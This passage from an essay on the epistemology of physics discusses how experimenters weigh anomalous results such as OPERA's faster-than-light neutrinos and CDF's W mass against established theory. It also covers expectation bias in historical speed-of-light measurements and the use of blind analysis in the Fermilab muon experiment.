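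Lyons recognises this problem and says it would be better to deal with uncertain errors directly than to raise the threshold for everyone. He passes on Bob Cousins's suggestion to ask how much larger the estimated errors would have to be to bring a result down to 5 sigma. For OPERA the answer was only about 35 percent, and the fibre alone caused an error ten times the team's estimate for all such effects. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) points out that chance usually stops being a believable explanation nearer 3 sigma than 5, provided that physicists have allowed for the number of places they searched. After that, they mostly have to decide between new physics and an uncontrolled error.

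### When caution protects a false theory

One objection is that physicists could use these arguments to defend any established theory. Einstein was right to suspect Kaufmann's data, but in 1957 a defender of parity could have doubted the cobalt experiment's correct result on the same grounds. If each result can shift the odds by at most a factor of 100, and the prior odds favour the established theory by a million to one, three independent results can only make the odds even, and a fourth is needed to favour the rival. Nobody is going to rebuild the Tevatron to check CDF's result, and few experiments are cheap enough to repeat that often.

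The calculation limits such stubbornness, because physicists have to keep the reduced odds after each result. Someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 and dismisses one anomaly as a probable error should start the next case at 10 to 1. Going back to 1,000 to 1 every time would make it impossible to learn from any number of experiments.

But anomalies accumulate in this way only if they support the same rival theory. Physicists perform thousands of experiments, and if 1 percent have a serious hidden fault, every thousand will produce about ten false anomalies even when the accepted theory is correct. These false anomalies should point in different directions, so cosmologists want to see whether unrelated methods repeat DESI's evidence that dark energy is changing.

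A sceptic can also say in advance what result would be convincing. Lee and Yang did this for parity by proposing tests, and the experiments gave clear answers within months of their paper. Caution does more harm when nobody can say what result would end it, or when physicists use it as a reason not to fund the next experiment.

### Expectation and blind analysis

Independent experiments may agree because the physicists running them knew what answer to expect. Peebles uses measurements of the speed of light as an example of different methods that agree, but for a time those measurements clustered around a wrong value.

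Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of speed-of-light measurements in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). Several measurements from the mid-1930s to the early 1940s gave values between about 299,768 and 299,776 km/s, even though the experimenters used two different methods. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, which is higher by about four times his stated uncertainty. By 1950, radar and microwave measurements were close to the modern value. Henrion and Fischhoff found more generally that physicists had tended to underestimate their uncertainties, and that published values often stayed close to earlier ones.

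This can happen without dishonesty. An experimenter who gets an unexpected value looks for mistakes, finds a real one and corrects it. If the new value agrees with earlier work, the search usually stops, and any other mistakes stay in the result. The OPERA team could easily have stopped too early, because its experiment had two faults, one in a fibre and one in a clock. Correcting only the fibre would have left the neutrinos roughly 15 nanoseconds late, which was compatible with the speed of light, but the team also corrected the clock.

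Experimenters' expectations may have caused the clustering, but a shared faulty correction or technique could also have caused it. Current W mass measurements other than CDF's agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only about 3 percent of the time. Either overcautious error estimates or luck could explain this.

In a *blind analysis*, physicists hide the answer from themselves until they have settled the method. For example, they may add a secret number to every result and remove it only after they have settled all the corrections. At Fermilab, several teams analysed the muon data separately, each with its own secret number. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) explain in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* that the collaboration revealed the value only when the teams' results were consistent. Near the end, the researchers discovered a tiny instability in their detectors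 and corrected for it before they knew whether the correction would move the final answer toward the prediction or away from it.

Blinding prevents researchers from ending an analysis when they like the answer, but it does not detect equipment faults such as OPERA's loose cable. OPERA and CDF both used blind analyses, and both results conflict with those of other experiments. Blinding also would not have corrected the 2020 prediction of the muon's magnetism or BICEP2's dust estimates.

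Physicists also make important decisions after seeing the results. If they search for further errors only when the revealed value surprises them, the bias returns. When experts left CDF out of the world average and based the muon prediction on lattice calculations, they knew that both choices would improve agreement with the Standard Model. They had good independent reasons for both, since CDF conflicted with the other W measurements and the collision experiments contradicted one another. But no one has yet explained either conflict.
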